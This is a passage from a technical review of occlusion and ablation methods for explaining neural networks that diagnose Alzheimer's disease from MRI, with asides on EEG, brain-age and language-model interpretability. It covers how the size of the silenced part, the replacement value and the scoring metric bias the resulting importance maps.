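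Silencing cubes instead of atlas regions can change the result a great deal. Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) tried both on one network in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. They had 969 scans from 344 people, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy, and put all of each person's scans in either the training data or the test data. The network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Its accuracy was 0.77 and its AUC was 0.78.

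For the heatmaps they used a test set of 30 patients and 30 healthy people. One method slid a cube of 40 by 40 by 40 voxels through each scan, and the other silenced the regions of a standard atlas one at a time. In both cases they recorded how far the probability of the target class fell, keeping the sign. They also made gradient maps. Finally, they added up the relevance (the scores in the heatmap) within each atlas region and divided by the total for the whole brain. In the patients, these regions had the largest shares:

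| Rank | Sliding cube | Atlas regions | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle temporal, 12.1% | Middle temporal, 29.7% | Middle temporal, 6.1% |
| 2 | Inferior temporal, 9.2% | Inferior temporal, 14.8% | Inferior temporal, 5.9% |
| 3 | Fusiform, 6.2% | Superior temporal, 4.4% | Fusiform, 4.6% |
| 4 | Parahippocampal, 5.4% | Hippocampus, 4.1% | Cerebellum (crus 1), 3.8% |

All three methods ranked the same two regions highest, but the middle temporal region's share was more than twice as large with atlas regions as with the cube. The gap was wider in healthy people, at 20.4% with atlas regions and 6.2% with the cube. Measured voxel by voxel, the cube's average map for patients was about twice as far from the atlas map as from the gradient map, even though the cube and atlas methods both work by silencing.

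Part of the gap arises because a large cube spreads the credit over neighbouring regions. For example, a network might use only the third of five regions in a row. A patch that covers three regions at a time then lowers the probability by 0.3 whenever it is centred on the second, third or fourth. The heatmap gives 0.3 to each of these, so the third region gets only a third of the total. Silencing the regions one by one would give it all of the credit. Rieke and colleagues used a cube 4 centimetres on each side, which is large enough to cover several temporal regions at once.

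The atlas method also found very little outside the temporal lobe. Rieke and colleagues attribute this to covering only one region at a time, since the network can still use the rest of the brain. Each region's share is its score divided by the total, so the middle temporal share can be high simply because few other regions scored anything.

Region size probably contributed too. If every voxel in a silenced region receives the region's whole drop in probability, as in Yang and colleagues' maps, adding up the voxels gives large regions higher totals. The middle temporal area is among the largest in this atlas. The hippocampus is much smaller, so its 4.1% may understate how much silencing it lowered the probability.

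Neither kind of silencing works well for a signal spread widely over the cortex, because no single cube or region covers all of it. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 20 patches of cortex. Its score starts at −5, each thinned patch adds 0.5, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability of disease. With all 20 patches thinned, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Silencing one patch lowers the score to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, while silencing all 20 lowers the probability to 0.007. A map made by silencing one patch at a time would therefore be almost blank, even though the network depends entirely on the cortex.

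Rieke and colleagues therefore recommend gradient maps when the relevant signal is likely to be spread out. Another option is to silence larger sets of regions together, such as a whole functional network. Rahman and colleagues point out that occlusion also gives little information about connections between distant regions, because it covers one neighbourhood at a time.

### How much to remove

The size of the silenced part affects the result even without summing over voxels. Silencing a larger region removes more information that the network could use and makes the altered scan more unusual, so a ranking of whole regions partly reflects their volume.

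Huang, Shihab and colleagues (2026) may have run into this in *An Explainable MRI-Conditioned Generative Framework for Gene-Feature Representations in Alzheimer's Disease*. They trained separate networks on two groups, with training sets of 1,196 and 89 people, and zeroed 110 atlas regions one at a time. They ranked the regions by how far the AUC fell, without correcting for region size. In the larger group, left-hemisphere white matter ranked first and right-hemisphere white matter eighth. In the smaller group, the right ranked first and the left second. Huang and colleagues read this as a consistent anatomical finding, in line with known white matter damage in Alzheimer's disease.

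Region size could explain some of this agreement, because the atlas treats each hemisphere's white matter as a single very large region in both groups, but it can't explain all of it. In the larger group, silencing the left white matter lowered the AUC by 0.018 and silencing the right lowered it by only 0.005, although the two are about the same size. Both hippocampi were also among the top four regions in that group, and this result is more convincing because silencing a hippocampus removes so little tissue.

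In *APOEFormer*, Nguyen, Woods and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a person carries APOE4, the gene variant that most raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's disease. When they silenced whole regions, white matter dominated the ranking. They then switched to a mask of fixed size, so that every region lost the same amount of tissue in each trial. They based its size on the second-smallest region in their atlas because the smallest contained too few voxels to have a measurable effect. They placed the mask at a random position inside a region, recorded the change in the prediction, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

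They report that the ranking then shifted towards cortical regions. But 11 of the 17 top regions they list are still labelled as white matter, and a twelfth is part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of white matter that joins the hemispheres. Either the model does respond to white matter or the correction was incomplete.

However, a fixed-size mask no longer tests what happens when the model loses the whole region. The mask may cover nearly all of a small region but only 2% of one fifty times larger, where the other 98% can supply the same information. This reverses the bias, so a large region with a repetitive signal now scores too low. The effects also become tiny. Masking part of the top-ranked region changed the prediction score by less than 0.0008 on average, while zeroing one blood measurement, creatinine, changed it by about eleven times as much. Nguyen and colleagues rightly call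 the ranking exploratory, since the study had only 23 people and ranked nearly 170 regions without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Correcting the finished map takes less computation than repeating the silencing, but it involves a similar choice. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* summarises each region by its mean relevance, and also plots the sum and the maximum because it isn't obvious which is easiest to interpret. These measures can rank regions differently. If a region of 1,000 voxels scores 0.002 at every voxel and one of 10,000 voxels scores 0.001, the small region has the higher mean but the large one has five times the sum. *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* uses the share of a region's voxels that exceed a threshold, which removes the direct effect of size but makes the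 ranking depend on the threshold.

An algorithm can also select the area to silence. Munroe and colleagues describe Meaningful Perturbations, which searches for the smallest mask that stops the model from classifying the image correctly. The mask can cross atlas borders, so it is harder to compare between people.

Silencing a whole region is usually the better way to test whether the network can work without a structure, while a fixed-size mask is usually better for finding where a given amount of tissue matters most. Reporting each region's volume beside its effect would help readers with either method.

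### Connectivity, electrodes and frequency bands

In a functional connectivity matrix, each brain region has one row and one column. *Sparsity‐guided multiple functional connectivity patterns for classification of schizophrenia via convolutional network* silences a region by replacing both with zeros. A region's size matters less here, because silencing any region removes the same number of correlations. With 90 regions, for example, it removes 89 of the matrix's 4,005 different correlations. Each of those 89 also involves a second region, so the effect never depends on the chosen region alone.

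EEG channels are also equal in size, since each electrode contributes the same number of voltage readings. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) silenced channels one at a time in networks that distinguish people with major depression from healthy volunteers. They used recordings from 30 people with depression and 28 without, kept 19 electrodes, and cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second segments.

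They compared three network designs. The first was an existing one with about 57,000 adjustable numbers. The other two were their own, with fewer than 2,000 each, and these reduce each channel to a single number before making the diagnosis. They trained each design 50 times on different random splits of the participants. The mean accuracies were 88.6% for the existing design and 83.2% and 83.9% for the new ones. They then set one channel at a time to zero in the test data and computed

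relative change = (accuracy with the channel silenced − original accuracy) / original accuracy

In the existing design, losing Cz, the electrode at the top of the head, could lower accuracy by about 25%, from 88.6% to roughly 66%. Other important electrodes were mostly along the midline or over the right side of the head. In the two new designs, losing any single channel had almost no effect.

All three designs had learned the same task from the same people, so depression alone can't explain the importance of Cz. The new designs must have used the electrodes despite their flat results, because they had no other input. Ellis and colleagues suggest that reducing each channel to one number forced these networks to spread what they learned across channels. That would be useful in a clinic where an electrode sometimes fails, but it would also prevent the channel map from singling out any channel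 as important.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They converted each recording into its component frequencies, set one band to zero in all channels, and converted it back. This time all three designs lost accuracy, mainly when the delta band (0–4 Hz) or the beta band (12–25 Hz) was removed. When a band is missing from every channel, no other electrode can supply it. Silencing only channels would have revealed almost nothing about the two new designs.

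An EEG electrode's position is also a much less precise guide to anatomy than an atlas region on an aligned MRI scan. Ellis and colleagues relate electrodes to the brain areas beneath them, such as F4 and C4 to the right middle frontal gyrus, but each electrode picks up activity from a wide area.

### A whole scan type

Models that combine several kinds of data usually turn each kind into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and make a prediction from all the embeddings together. To silence a scan type, the investigator replaces its embedding with a fixed one, such as all zeros, and leaves the others unchanged. The change in the prediction shows how much the trained model relies on that scan type.

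Nguyen and colleagues' model takes structural MRI, images of blood flow in the brain, several blood tests, gut bacteria and basic clinical data. The researchers zeroed the embeddings of these inputs in many combinations to estimate Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over different sets of the other inputs. Blood metabolites had the highest average value, at 0.449, followed by the other blood measures and the gut bacteria, at 0.339 to 0.357. Both types of brain image had lower values.

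They also trained the model on each kind of data alone. Blood metabolites again gave the highest accuracy, 62%, but structural MRI was now second, at 55%. The two rankings can differ because a combined model may make little use of an informative scan. The difference here may also be noise. The ten test sets had four people each, so 62% and 55% differ by about three predictions out of forty.

A hospital that wants to know whether it can skip an expensive scan should retrain the model without that scan, because a model trained with it has not adapted to its absence.

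### One patient or a group

An occlusion heatmap starts as a map for one person, which Munroe and colleagues call a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. A doctor checking a diagnosis needs the patient's own map, but most publications print an average. *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* averages the occlusion maps of all its participants with Alzheimer's disease, then averages over the voxels in each atlas region. *Adopting transfer learning for neuroimaging* makes a separate map for each diagnosis, including one based only on people with dementia with Lewy bodies.

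Averaging maps across patients reduces noise, but the average may not match any individual patient. Suppose that in 70 of 100 patients, silencing the temporal lobe lowers the predicted probability of disease by 0.30 and silencing the parietal cortex has no effect, while in the other 30 the reverse is true. The average map shows a drop of 0.21 for the temporal lobe and 0.09 for the parietal cortex, the same as if every patient had those two values. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a region can appear blank on the average map although silencing it changes the prediction in every patient.

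Rieke and colleagues saw such differences. In some patients the relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe, and in others the cortex played a crucial role. The shares in the table above don't show this because they are averages over all 30 patients. An average over everyone with a diagnosis can also mix people the network classified correctly with people it misclassified, whose maps show what contributed to the error.

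The variation between patients may be real, since Alzheimer's disease has several patterns of atrophy, but it could also come from noise in single maps. Researchers can check by silencing the same regions in a second scan of each person. If the differences persist, they can preserve them by averaging within atrophy subtypes or by reporting the share of patients in whom each region had a clear effect.

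## What is put in place of the silenced part

A trained network needs a number at every position of its input, so silencing a region of a scan always means replacing its values with others. The usual replacement is zero, which has a meaning in a brain scan. In a gray matter map, it means that the voxel contains no gray matter. In a T1-weighted scan, the standard kind of structural MRI, fluid is dark, so a zeroed patch resembles fluid. Alzheimer's disease has a similar effect, because fluid fills the space left by lost tissue.

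Rieke and colleagues suspected that this had distorted their maps. With the sliding cube, the cerebellum and insula were among the four highest-ranked regions in healthy people but not in patients. They speculated that the network might respond to the cube as if it were atrophy, so that covering some areas raised the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease. They didn't test this, and their zeros may not have represented missing tissue. They had rescaled each voxel to average zero over the training scans, so a zero inserted after that step would be an average value. They don't specify whether they inserted the zeros before or after rescaling.

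This kind of confusion would affect healthy people's maps and patients' maps differently. Suppose a network depends mainly on the hippocampus and gives a healthy person a 10% probability of Alzheimer's disease. Zeroing the hippocampus raises this to 80%, so the region looks very important. In a patient whose hippocampus has already shrunk, zeroing it only raises the probability from 95% to 97%. The patient's map then shows almost no effect at the hippocampus, even though the network's diagnosis depends on it.

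Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, made this their main objection to occlusion, and Munroe and colleagues repeat the warning in their review. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe the more general problem. If an altered scan is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, a drop in performance could come from where the scan was changed or from how it was changed. They add that most neuroimaging researchers don't train their networks on altered scans, so the problem affects most published occlusion maps.

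### Lost information and the reaction to the substitute

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from silencing into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried about the particular input. Spoofing is the effect of false information that the replacement adds. Spoofing can make the model respond as if it had received a different input, or in a way it never responded to any training example.

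Let L(i ← r) be the average loss when part i has the replacement value r, and let r* be the constant that makes this loss as small as possible. Then

silencing effect = [L(i ← r*) − L(nothing silenced)] + [L(i ← r) − L(i ← r*)]

The first bracket is the increase in expected loss when the part is replaced by r*, the constant that does the least harm. The second is the further increase from using the actual replacement instead of r*. This further increase can't be negative if the replacement is independent of the person whose scan is being tested. For a constant, this follows from the definition of r*. For a randomly drawn value, the expected loss is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The first bracket may not measure only the loss of the part's information, because even r* may introduce a little error of its own.

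The invented two-input model from the first section shows how much this can matter. Its output was 0.8·x₁ + 0.2·x₂, and silencing the temporal cortex input x₂ had an effect of 0.0025 when the substitute was the average (0.75) and 0.01 when it was zero. The best constant is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.01, the same as with nothing silenced. The first bracket is therefore zero, and both earlier effects came entirely from the substitute.

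Li and Janson compare the silenced model's predictions with the intact model's, rather than with the true labels. By that measure, the best constant for x₂ is its average, and the effect of silencing x₂ is 0.0075. The two results are consistent because silencing x₂ changes this model's predictions but, with a suitable constant, doesn't make them less accurate.

### Zero, the average and another person's tissue

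Setting the silenced part to zero leaves the rest of the scan intact and is easy to reproduce, but zero is further from the normal value of some inputs than of others. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network*, trained a network to work out a rat's position from the activity of 63 neurons in its hippocampus. They then set the activity of one neuron at a time to zero. Silencing neuron 55 raised the average error most, from 12.50 to 14.72 centimetres.

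Neuron 55 had no clear preferred location and was probably an inhibitory cell, and earlier research had found that such cells carry little information about position. But it fired four times as often as any other neuron, so zeroing it changed the input the most. It ranked only 47th by a gradient measure. Across all the neurons, the damage from zeroing correlated with firing rate (0.50). The same bias could affect tests on brain scans, because zeroing bright tissue changes the input more than zeroing dark tissue.

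Replacing each voxel in the silenced region with its average over many aligned scans avoids leaving a hole, because the region keeps a typical brightness and roughly the right shape. But an average of many brains is blurred, and if half the training scans come from patients, it also includes some of their atrophy. The average can also be a value that never occurs in a real scan, such as 1 for a voxel that is 0 in half the people and 2 in the other half.

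Permutation replaces a person's region with the same region from someone else. The tissue is real and has a normal texture, and the region varies across the test set exactly as it did before. Permutation breaks the match between the region and the rest of the brain. In *Accelerated MRI-predicted brain ageing and its associations with cardiometabolic and brain disorders*, Kolbeinsson, Filippi and colleagues (2020) used permutation on a network that estimates age from MRI. They trained the network on 3,067 healthy volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and its average error on other healthy volunteers was 2.87 years.

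Kolbeinsson and colleagues permuted 139 regions one at a time. Permuting raised the average error by more than 0.10 years, or about five weeks, for only six of them: three parts of the left cerebellum, the right hippocampus, the left amygdala and the left insular cortex. Every other region had a smaller but measurable effect. They suggest that the network may have learned a global pattern as well as local ones. They warn that imperfect alignment creates artefacts at the region's borders, where the borrowed tissue may not line up with the surrounding brain. Repeating the permutation and averaging the results reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

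Permutation also gives the model false evidence. If a 50-year-old's scan contains a 75-year-old's hippocampus, the network loses correct information about age and receives wrong information instead. In a linear model, replacing an input of weight w and variance σ² with its average produces a mean squared change in the output of w²σ². Replacing it with a random person's value produces a mean squared change of 2w²σ², so half of the effect is due to the substitute. For x₂ in the invented model, the two figures are 0.0075 and 0.015. Choosing donors of similar age and sex would make the scans more realistic, but in a brain-age network it would also restore much of the information that the experiment is meant to remove.

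### The Swap Test

Nigri and colleagues exchange tissue on purpose between people with opposite diagnoses. Their Swap Test explains one person's scan as follows:

1. Choose a random reference scan from the opposite group. For a scan that the network classified as Alzheimer's disease, this is a healthy person it classified correctly. For a scan it classified as healthy, it is a correctly classified patient.
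2. Copy a cube from the person's scan into the same position in the reference scan.
3. Run the altered reference scan through the network and record the probability of Alzheimer's disease.
4. Repeat for every position of the cube to make a heatmap.
5. Repeat with other reference scans and average the heatmaps.

The Swap Test leaves the person's own scan intact and measures how far each piece of it can shift the prediction when copied into someone else's scan. If a cube from a patient's left hippocampus raises a healthy person's predicted probability of disease, the network is using that cube as evidence of disease. The test deliberately measures what Li and Janson call spoofing, so it doesn't show how well the network would perform without the region.

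Nigri and colleagues compared the Swap Test with ordinary occlusion on four networks, using cubes 20 voxels wide and five reference scans. No one knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, so they tested two properties that a good one should have. One is continuity, which means that nearly identical scans should get nearly identical heatmaps. They altered each scan slightly and measured the distance between the heatmaps before and after, so lower values are better. For comparison, the average distance between heatmaps of different scans was 30.6.

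Selectivity means that the regions a heatmap marks as important should matter when they are removed. To test it, they made a second heatmap by swapping or occluding everything except the cube, and correlated it with the first. A region that lowers the prediction when it alone is missing should raise it when it alone remains, so the correlation should be strongly negative. The figures are averages over 50 scans:

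| Network | Continuity, Swap Test | Continuity, occlusion | Selectivity, Swap Test | Selectivity, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, slices | 16.9 | 30.4 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| VGG16, slices | 17.4 | 24.9 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| AlexNet, 3D | 16.0 | 37.9 | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| VGG16, 3D | 15.5 | 41.9 | −0.49 | 0.04 |

The Swap Test did better than occlusion on both measures in every network. In the two 3D networks, slightly changing a scan changed its occlusion map by more than the typical difference between the maps of two different scans. In one patient's scan, occlusion marked an area outside the brain as relevant, while the Swap Test marked the hippocampus.

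The selectivity comparison puts occlusion at a disadvantage, though. Reversing the Swap Test still produces a nearly complete brain with one foreign cube, whereas reversing occlusion leaves a single cube, only 0.8% of the volume, in an otherwise empty image. A network's response to such an image is a poor guide to how it responds to a scan with one small hole. Some of the Swap Test's advantage in continuity may come from averaging over five reference scans. The results are good evidence that zeroed cubes give unstable maps, but weaker evidence that the Swap Test finds the right regions.

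Swapping also introduces artefacts. Nigri and colleagues aligned the scans by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing them, without bending one brain to fit another, so folds and borders don't meet exactly at the edges of the cube. The result also depends on the reference group. For example, if the healthy references are younger than the patient, a region may raise the predicted probability because of ordinary ageing.

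### Simulated atrophy

Another option is to replace the silenced part with values that imitate the disease. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a network on gray matter maps from 663 people to separate healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. They then moved a cube 30 millimetres wide through one healthy person's scan, halving the gray matter values inside the cube. The person's hippocampus had the volume expected for someone of that age, sex and head size, and the network's initial estimate of the probability of disease was 20%.

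This experiment shows where a loss of tissue would move the model's prediction for a healthy scan towards a diagnosis. Zeroing is hard to interpret because it resembles atrophy, but here the resemblance is intentional, and a 50% loss is less extreme than an empty cube. Simulated atrophy raised the predicted probability when applied to the same regions that the group's other heatmaps had marked, mainly in the medial temporal lobe. But the study tested only one person, and real atrophy follows the shape of the tissue instead of stopping at the faces of a cube.

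The maps also contained rings around the most important areas, because relevance was highest when the cube just touched such an area. Dyrba and colleagues relate this to the way a partly covered structure looks thinner. This suggests that the network responded more to thinning than to an even loss of gray matter. The map is also misleading about location, because each result is assigned to the voxel at the cube's centre and the peaks therefore lie about 15 millimetres outside the structure that caused them.

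Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe an experiment that raised gray matter values in patients' scans, rather than removing them, to find out which areas had to look healthy again before the network changed its diagnosis.

### Editing the scan with a generative model

These methods all replace a region of the scan. In *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher (2024) tried to silence a property, the volume of the hippocampus, while leaving a hippocampus in the scan. They did this by giving every person the same volume, so that it couldn't help the network tell patients from healthy people.

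The difficulty is in changing the volume realistically. They used a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two halves. The encoder compresses a scan into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder D turns such a list back into a scan. Because the decoder has learned from real scans, small changes to z tend to produce plausible anatomy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the scan as z and decode it again.
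2. Measure the feature f, here hippocampal volume, in the decoded scan and compare it with the average over the dataset.
3. Move z a small step in the direction that brings the volume closer to the average fastest.
4. Decode the new z, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the volume reaches the average.

The update in step 3 is

z_new = z − s · α · ∇_z f(D(z))

where α is the step size, s is 1 if the volume is too large and −1 if it is too small, and ∇_z f(D(z)) is the direction in which the volume grows fastest as z changes. Afterwards, the spread of volumes was less than 2% of the original.

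The classifier had learned to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in a dataset of 925. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on patients and its accuracy on healthy people, was 0.821. Guessing would give 0.5. Encoding and decoding the scans without editing them lowered it only to 0.816, so the generative model itself did little harm. Jin and colleagues then set three features to their averages, one at a time. They did this first through the generative model and then by changing the voxels directly in whichever direction altered the feature fastest:

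| Feature set to its average | Balanced accuracy, generative model | Balanced accuracy, direct voxel edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 0.530 | 0.772 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Average brightness | 0.806 | 0.819 |

The classifier lost about 90% of its advantage over guessing when the generative model was used to equalise hippocampal volume, but only about 15% with the direct edit, which also gave more varied results between training runs. Out-of-distribution inputs therefore don't always exaggerate a part's importance. A likely explanation is that the direct edit changed the measured volume through small adjustments to many voxels, without producing the shape of a larger or smaller hippocampus that the classifier had learned to recognise.

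The drop to 0.530 is large partly because the classifier had little else to use. Jin and colleagues had cropped the scans to the area around the hippocampi and blanked out the background, so the network couldn't use the ventricles, the amygdala or the cortex. A network trained on whole brains might lose much less. The generative model may also have changed more than volume. If small hippocampi in the training scans tended to have a particular texture or outline, moving along the learned pattern would change those features too.

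As a control, the researchers set ten random combinations of voxel values to their averages, and accuracy stayed at 0.816. They also tested the method on artificial images of ellipses, where they knew the right answer because only aspect ratio separated the two classes. Equalising aspect ratio lowered accuracy from 0.872 to 0.494, which is about chance. But equalising vertical position, which was unrelated to the classes, still lowered it to 0.750. A drop of ten points with this method can therefore be an artefact, so the random control is needed to judge a result.

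Whole brains are harder to edit. In *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted six generative models to change the volumes of chosen regions in 3D scans. They concluded that the field needs designs that better capture how parts of the brain depend on one another. If a model shrinks the hippocampus without enlarging the fluid space beside it, the edited scan has the same kind of mismatch as a swapped cube.

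### Replacement values inside the network

The replacement value also matters for a hidden unit, even though a unit has no anatomy to imitate. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's output with its average did more harm than setting it to zero. This makes sense for many image networks, in which a unit outputs zero whenever its feature is absent. But *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the components of transformers, the networks behind language models, have no null value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary choice.

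Li and Janson's solution is optimal ablation, which uses the constant r* from the formula above. They cannot calculate r* directly, so they start from the component's average output and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences where it had to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 33.0% of the effect of using the average and 17.7% of the effect of using a value from another sentence. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the substitute. The last two figures suggest that a value from another input does nearly twice as much damage as the average, much as in the linear case.

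The exaggeration varied enough between components to change their ranking. Li and Janson compared the ranking from each replacement with the ranking from a more careful one, which took each component's output from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both the average and values from other sentences, and 0.590 for zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found that the replacement affects rankings. It ranked components by silencing them one at a time, and the AUC for finding a known set of components ranged from 0.603 with zero to 0.753 with the average.

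The choice of replacement can matter much more when an investigator silences many parts at once. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a test that keeps only a small group of components and replaces all the others. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when the replacement values came from other inputs. Zero gave the higher rate because it also removed the components that had opposed the prediction, not because of anything in the group under test.

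Optimal ablation would suit a brain-scan network, since an investigator could fit one constant for each filter. The constants should be fitted on different scans from those used to measure the effect, or the effect will look too small. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the network's internal state is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, in all but a special case, replacing individual units with values from other inputs will eventually create states that never occur naturally.

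In the simplest example, the natural values of two units fill a circle of radius r. One input gives the values (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. Mixing values from different inputs can always produce an unnatural combination like this unless the natural values fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that any value of one unit can occur with any value of the other. Permuting brain regions can likewise combine a very small hippocampus with narrow ventricles, which may each be common in a dataset but never occur in the same person.

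Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. Such a state is harmless if its difference from natural states has no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input h by weights W, for example, adding a deviation v changes nothing when Wv = 0. The state is harmful if it activates pathways that stay inactive on real inputs, because the output may then change as the investigator expected, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones, which they describe as a first step. A simpler check for a clinical network is to measure whether its internal values after silencing are further from its normal values on real scans than those normal values are from one another.

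### Removing the part and training again

Retraining is a more thorough answer to the out-of-distribution problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. They therefore replaced pixels in both the training and test images and trained new networks from scratch. They developed this procedure, called remove and retrain, to judge whether heatmaps identify the most informative pixels.

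The substitute can itself greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested a network that classified 76.68% of a standard set of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

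However, the retrained network is a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their own experiments shows why it matters. They generated data with 16 inputs according to

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends only on whether z is positive. The list a is nonzero for only four inputs, so only those four carry any signal. The noise η reaches all 16 inputs and is about ten times as strong as the signal. When they removed the 12 inputs without signal from a trained linear model, its accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the other four.

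The first result correctly shows that the original model depended on the 12 inputs, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as an error that retraining corrects. Those inputs are suppressors. They reveal the noise η, which the model can then subtract from the inputs that carry the signal, so removing them damages a model that relies on them. The retrained model does well because it has learned to cancel the noise using only the four inputs it has left, which shows that the task doesn't require the other 12. Similarly, a network retrained without the hippocampus might learn to use the amygdala and entorhinal cortex and be nearly as accurate as before, even if the original network performed poorly without it.

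Retraining also takes much more computation than silencing. Dyrba and colleagues' fairly small network took about 35 minutes to train on one computer. Retraining it five times for each of 110 atlas regions, with that region removed, would take just over 13 days, whereas silencing the same regions in a finished network requires no training. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the retraining procedure has a persistent bias related to how blurry a heatmap is. If the removed pixels differ from image to image, the shape of the gap can also reveal the answer, but removing the same atlas region from everyone avoids this.

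Retraining is the right experiment for a researcher who wants to know whether the cortex alone contains enough information to detect Alzheimer's disease. But a hospital that wants to know why its installed network flagged a patient has to test that network, even if every replacement value is imperfect. It can at least repeat the test with two or three replacement values and place more trust in the regions that matter under all of them.

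## Measuring the change and checking that it repeats

A silencing experiment produces two predictions for each person in the test set, one from the intact network and one with the part silenced. The investigator has to summarize these pairs in a single number, and which region looks most important can depend on the number chosen. The investigator then has to check whether that number would be similar for other patients or after retraining the network.

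### Choosing a score

For a diagnosis, the investigator can compare the accuracy, the average loss, or the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. A common loss is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is near zero when the probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

These scores can conflict, as in this invented example where silencing one region changes the predictions for three people. The last column uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which a sigmoid output unit converts into the probability p.

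| Person | Probability of the true diagnosis | Correct before / after | Change in probability | Change in log loss | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 → 0.60 | yes / yes | −0.35 | +0.46 | −2.54 |
| B | 0.52 → 0.48 | yes / no | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.999 → 0.98 | yes / yes | −0.02 | +0.02 | −3.01 |

Person A's diagnosis is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Person B's prediction barely changes, but this is the only one of the three changes that lowers accuracy. Person C has the largest change in log-odds.

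Test loss can also rise in real networks while accuracy stays stable. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* reports this pattern late in training for networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters. The networks probably became more confident about the images they were already getting wrong.

Log loss is usually the better choice for small test sets, but one person can dominate the average. If silencing lowers the probability given to the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.001 for one person out of 60, the average log loss rises by 0.11 even if the other 59 predictions stay the same. Reporting how many people's loss rose would reveal this.

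AUC depends only on how the network ranks people. If silencing lowers everyone's log-odds of disease by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, though many patients may fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues trained 50 networks on different selections of people to detect Alzheimer's disease in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022). The mix of men and women in the training data seemed to affect accuracy more than AUC. They think this is plausible because accuracy also requires choosing a threshold, which depends on the data.

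The usual score for brain age is the mean absolute error in years, which can miss large changes in the predictions. Suppose a network estimates the ages of two 60-year-olds as 63 and 57, and silencing a region changes the estimates to 57 and 63. Each estimate has moved by six years, but the mean error is still three years. The average size of the change in the predictions shows how much the model responds to the region, while the change in error shows whether the region makes the model more accurate.

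Correlation with true age has a different weakness. It would not change if leaving out a brain network added five years to every estimate. *The Vital Role of Central Executive Network in Brain Age* left one network at a time out of an age model and compared the correlations with and without it, using a test for correlations measured on the same people (Steiger's Z). The study predicted age from the remaining regions alone, so this was not silencing.

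A map of changes in brain-age error should stay in years, because rescaling it can hide how large the effects are. *Enhancing Brain Age Prediction and Neurodegeneration Detection with Contrastive Learning* covered 2,197 cubes of the scan one at a time and recorded the change in mean absolute error for each. It then cut off the most extreme 5% of values at either end and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. After that, a map whose largest effect is two days can look the same as one whose largest effect is two years, and zero on the map no longer means zero effect.

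### Saturation and apparent improvements

In the table above, silencing lowered person C's log-odds slightly more than person A's, but C's probability fell by only 0.02. A sigmoid levels off near 0 and 1, so a probability near either end can change little even when the log-odds change a lot, which is called saturation. If silencing had lowered A's log-odds by 3.01, as it did C's, A's probability would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.48, a drop about 25 times as large as C's.

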